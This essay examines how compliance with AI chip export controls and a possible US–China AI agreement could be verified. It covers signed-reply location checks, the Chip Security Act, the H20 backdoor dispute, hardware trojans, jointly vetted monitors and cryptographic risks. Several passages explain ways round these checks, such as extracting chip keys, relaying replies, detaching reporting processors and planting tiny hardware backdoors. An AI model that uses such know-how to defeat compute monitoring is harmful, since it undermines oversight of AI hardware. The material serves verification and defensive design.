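An inspector who counts a chip in Malaysia in March cannot tell whether it is still there in June. If the chip could report its own location, inspectors could visit less often. The US Congress is close to passing a law that could require exported AI chips to do this. Chinese officials treated the idea as a threat soon after American legislators proposed it. They would probably distrust any other monitoring equipment designed by an American company, just as American officials would distrust equipment designed by Huawei.

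### Chips that report their location

The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip, and notes how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

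Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, and the message has to travel both ways:

**greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round trip − signing time, in milliseconds) ÷ 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server, even if signing the reply took no time. A smuggler could keep the chip somewhat farther away by using a chain of radio relays, since signals travel about 1.5 times as fast through air as through optical fiber, so a cautious inspector would use 1,500 km. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so tampering with the connection can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

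Timing a chip's replies to a server works well for some borders. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server by fibre, or 17 milliseconds through air. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip isn't in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip could take that long just to sign its reply.

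An AI agreement would need to locate chips more precisely than export controls do. American inspectors would want to know whether a chip had been moved from a declared data centre in Guizhou to a hidden one in the next province. They would need a guarded server at or very near the declared site, and chips that sign responses to it quickly.

All of this depends on the secret key staying in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting it the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could load it onto a cheap computer in Singapore, which would respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to repeat the extraction for every chip. But H200s sell for about 750,000 yuan each in mainland China, so he could afford to spend a lot on each extraction.

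Researchers keep finding cheaper ways to extract such keys. In October 2025 an American team described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. The team recovered the keys that Intel processors use to certify their security, and used them to undermine the matching protections on Nvidia's AI chips. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, but a government would have far better equipment.

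Scher and Thiergart also suggest adding a small second processor to existing chips to do the reporting. A smuggler might then not need the key. He could leave the second processor in Singapore and ship the AI chip without it, unless a tamper-proof enclosure held the two together.

A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret than a slow response. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected from the internet for security. If a million exported chips had to report and 1 percent were not responding at any given time, officials would have 10,000 chips to investigate.

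### The Chip Security Act

The bill now before Congress was close to passing but had not passed by 9 December 2026. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, but neither chamber has passed it as a standalone bill.

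Its supporters instead attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version contains the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress should pass it within days. The president would then have to sign it.

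Accounts of the act often describe it as a requirement to put trackers in chips. It is looser than that. Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out the terms on 28 June, though negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism could be any of these:

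- periodic audits at the customer's site
- periodic statements from an American-based company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks through a trusted server, using software or firmware
- anything else that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers, and would not have to require any physical change to the chip. Under a separate provision, the Secretary would assess stronger mechanisms within two years and could then take two more years, until around the end of 2030, to impose them.

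Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move chips back before the auditors arrive. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is sound. She also notes that the 2025 version of the act had shorter deadlines.

The act would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, which amounts to a chip registry for every country except the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would require ten more employees, or one for every 1,000 silent chips in the example above, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

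The act exempts chips inside the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about American computing power. An agreement based on this kind of tracking would need a new law to cover American data centres.

Nvidia has already built much of what a location check needs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was to work first on Blackwell chips. Installation was to be optional, so smugglers would leave it off their chips.

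In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible given the software Nvidia has built. But estimating a cooperative customer's location is much easier than catching a hostile customer, so Nvidia and the trade group may have had different tasks in mind.

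### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, its weaker chip for the Chinese market. Backdoors are hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a chip. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator cited calls in Congress for advanced chips to carry location tracking, and claims by American AI specialists that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

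Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both the Chinese government and American legislators. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit such features.

A social media account linked to Chinese state television then said the H20 was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly, and Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it, particularly for government work. That month, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The report did not contradict Nvidia's denial, which concerned its chips, but it is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials.

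By late August Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on the H20. The company sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and said large orders had not come in.

Security may not have been the regulator's main concern. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said in July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and Chinese officials reportedly took offence. The Chinese government also wanted customers for Huawei. But Chinese officials did have grounds for suspicion. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American agents had opened parcels of network equipment and planted surveillance devices in it before delivery.

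### Whether tracking pushes buyers towards Chinese chips

No committee had approved the Chip Security Act when the regulator summoned Nvidia. Beijing could evidently use even a proposed law against an American product. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Chinese officials objected again in July 2026, when senators moved to add the three chip bills to the defence act.

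Huizenga's wording is unlikely to reassure them. It includes an assurance that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). Read literally, this leaves the Secretary free to require either under other powers.

Location tracking probably has only a small effect on China's choices. Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before Congress discussed location checks, and it later held back H200s too. Another bill in the defence act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so few new American chips would go there with or without trackers.

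The effect could be larger in other countries. A data centre in the Gulf or South-east Asia might prefer a Huawei chip that doesn't report to Washington. Huizenga's amendment allows for this by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if export-control powers have not dealt with a large enough supply of untracked foreign chips. Huawei can't yet supply many such buyers. If its output grows as quickly as in the higher forecasts, the waiver could become important around the time the stronger mechanisms are ready.

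The draft also offers buyers an incentive, because the Secretary may recommend looser export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms. If a Malaysian company could get a licence faster by accepting location checks, it might keep buying from Nvidia. Chinese companies are unlikely to get such an offer under current policy.

### Why security features require trust in the manufacturer

A chip could report on its work as well as its location. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view of that work, with the smallest margins of error. Three existing features would provide most of what this requires. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its first program carries the manufacturer's signature, and each program then checks the next. Confidential computing encrypts work so that even the data centre's owner can't read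 it. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about which software it is running. Together they could let a chip keep an accurate log of its work and show inspectors only the parts they need.

The manufacturer could defeat all three. It holds the key used to approve new firmware, so it could approve a version that reports false information. It could keep copies of the chips' secret keys, or issue valid keys to an ordinary computer programmed to imitate a thousand idle chips. It could also add a hidden circuit to the design.

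Who has to worry about this depends on who made the chip and where it is.

| Chip | Location | Who would have to trust a rival's manufacturer | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Chinese inspectors | False reports of compliance |
| Nvidia | China | The Chinese owner | Spying or remote shutdown |
| Huawei | China | American inspectors | False reports of compliance |

American inspectors in China could rely on the manufacturer only for Nvidia chips, which make up a shrinking share of Chinese computing power. Chinese inspectors in the United States could not rely on the manufacturer for any chips. Built-in security features were therefore never much use to Beijing, and they become less useful to Washington as the supply chains separate.

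Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it is to check a foreign supplier's equipment, even with the supplier's help. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British security officials, examined the company's telecoms products. In 2019 the centre's oversight board could still give only limited assurance, partly because staff couldn't confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in the equipment. British officials blamed the defects the centre found on poor engineering, not the Chinese state.

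In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment. American sanctions were about to force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British experts concluded that they could no longer guarantee the security of its future products. They had spent ten years learning to assess Huawei's existing supply chain and would have had to start again with the new one.

### Looking for a hidden circuit

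In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a hardware backdoor about the size of a single logic gate. Its capacitor collects a little charge whenever a particular wire switches. Ordinary programs let the charge leak away, but an unusual sequence of instructions fills the capacitor and gives the attacker full control of the processor. A normal factory test would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

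One remedy is to take chips apart and compare them with their designs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, so the manufacturer would not know in advance which ones they would examine. They would strip away the layers, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and use software to compare the images with the published layout. If 1 percent of a batch had a backdoor, a sample of 300 chips would very probably include at least one with it.

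Inspectors can examine a smaller sample if every chip comes from the same masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern, because a change to the masks affects the whole batch. But cheating might require only one altered device at an important site. Inspectors should therefore also assign the remaining devices to sites at random, so that the manufacturer can't choose where the altered one goes.

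Comparing chips with their design files works fairly well on older chips. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested the method on four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. One team introduced 40 small differences between the chips and their design files, and another team found all but three, which were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks that each do one simple operation.

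A person can check 500 alarms by hand, but at the same alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. An H100 also has much smaller features than the chips in the Bochum tests. Imaging technology is improving. In 2024, physicists at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to picture part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but they needed a particle accelerator and scanned only a tiny piece.

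Some alterations don't change a chip's visible pattern. In 2013 researchers showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon. Others later found that electron microscopes can reveal these changes too, with extra steps. Inspectors would have to keep adding such tests as researchers invent new attacks.

Inspectors also need to compare the scan with a design they trust. Baker and colleagues propose open-source designs for the security parts of AI chips, which experts from both countries could study. Some open security designs already exist, including OpenTitan, a security chip developed by Google and others that reached commercial production in 2024. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have published a similar design, called Caliptra, that can be built into larger chips.

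An open security block would not be enough to make an AI chip trustworthy, because a backdoor could be in any of the billions of transistors around it. Checking those transistors would require Nvidia and Huawei to give the other side their complete designs, which are among their most valuable secrets. It seems very unlikely that either government could soon vet the other's AI chips well enough to rely on what the chips report.

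### Monitors simple enough to check

A power meter or network tap needs far less circuitry than an AI chip, so the two sides could plausibly check one together. They could publish the design and have it made with a 40-nanometre or older process. The Bochum researchers found every alteration in chips made with such processes, and fabs in both China and the West can make them. Production would also be easy, because a standard wafer holds about 2,500 dies of 25 square millimetres, so a million monitors would need only about 400 wafers.

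In 2019 the arms control researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector for inspecting nuclear warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. An old 6502 is unlikely to contain a backdoor meant for warhead inspections decades later, and its features are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope.

Chips made with old processes are slower. A 40-nanometre chip can easily record power readings, but it would have difficulty handling the terabytes of data that pass between neighbouring AI chips each second. Taps for those links would need newer processes, which are harder to check. This is another reason to place the monitors where less data flows, such as at the edge of the data centre.

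The country under inspection would need proof that a monitor leaks no secrets, while the inspectors would need proof that it reports the truth. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on the same conflict for nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002. They designed equipment that measures a warhead's plutonium behind a barrier and shows only a red or green light. Russian and American scientists demonstrated a version at Sarov in 2009, but no treaty has used it. The demonstration is an encouraging sign that AI monitors could meet both needs technically, but developing them may take a long time, since the warhead demonstration came 13 years after the work began.

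The two sides could also install one monitor from each country on the same cable. If one monitor produced a false record, it would not match the other's. But every foreign device in a data centre is another chance to spy, so guards would have to make sure that neither monitor could send anything out except through a channel that both sides can read.

Trusted clusters pose a harder problem because they need real AI chips to re-run declared work. A sealed room with no outside connection can stop a backdoored chip from leaking secrets, but the chip could still give false answers. If the cluster uses Huawei chips to check work done on Huawei chips, the Chinese operator supplies the data for the check and could hide a signal in it that makes the chips report a match. Inspectors could buy the chips at random from commercial stock, so the manufacturer would have to put the backdoor in a great many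 chips. They could also repeat part of the work on Nvidia chips, although the results would match only approximately.

These remedies are at very different stages.

| Remedy | What exists now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Nvidia software that customers can install | Keys that withstand a government laboratory, and a way to cover unwilling owners |
| Open security designs | Commercial chips such as OpenTitan | Joint vetting and use throughout leading AI chips |
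| Random sampling | Well-understood statistics | Access to production lines and large stocks |
| Comparing scans with designs | Good results on chips at 40 nanometres and above | A practical method for modern AI chips |
| Simple monitors | Prototypes for nuclear inspections | A jointly vetted model for AI data centres |
| Trusted clusters | Detailed proposals | A cluster that both governments guard |

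Simple monitors look like the best place to start, since every step in making and checking one has at least worked in a laboratory. They would also be useful if the supply chains split completely, because neither side would have to trust the other's AI chips.

### Replacing cryptography that fails

Digital signatures protect nearly everything described here, from location reports to firmware updates. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American post-quantum standards, meant to resist future quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed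 that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

It is therefore unclear whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in AI chips. If they do, a smuggler could impersonate every chip that uses the broken signature method without opening any of them, whereas a stolen key lets him impersonate only one. Stored evidence would also be at risk. If inspectors kept encrypted records of a laboratory's training runs for ten years, anyone who broke the encryption during that time could read them all.

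A monitor might stay in a data centre for a decade, so its designers have to assume that some of its cryptography will fail in that time. A software update can replace most of the algorithms, but manufacturers often fix the one that checks updates at startup permanently in the silicon. An attacker who breaks that algorithm can install their own update, and the owner may have to scrap the device. A hash-based signature is a sensible choice here because it depends on fewer mathematical assumptions than most signatures. The US National Security Agency already recommends hash-based signatures for firmware.

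The two governments would probably also disagree about whose cryptographic algorithms to use. China has its own standards and has reason to distrust American ones. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in an official American standard for generating random numbers. A monitor could sign every record twice, with an American algorithm and a Chinese one, so that a forger would have to break both.

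If a monitor's algorithms can be replaced, anyone who can install a better algorithm can also install a backdoor. The monitor should therefore accept an update only if both governments have signed it. Either government could then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on what happens to a site while its monitors are out of date.
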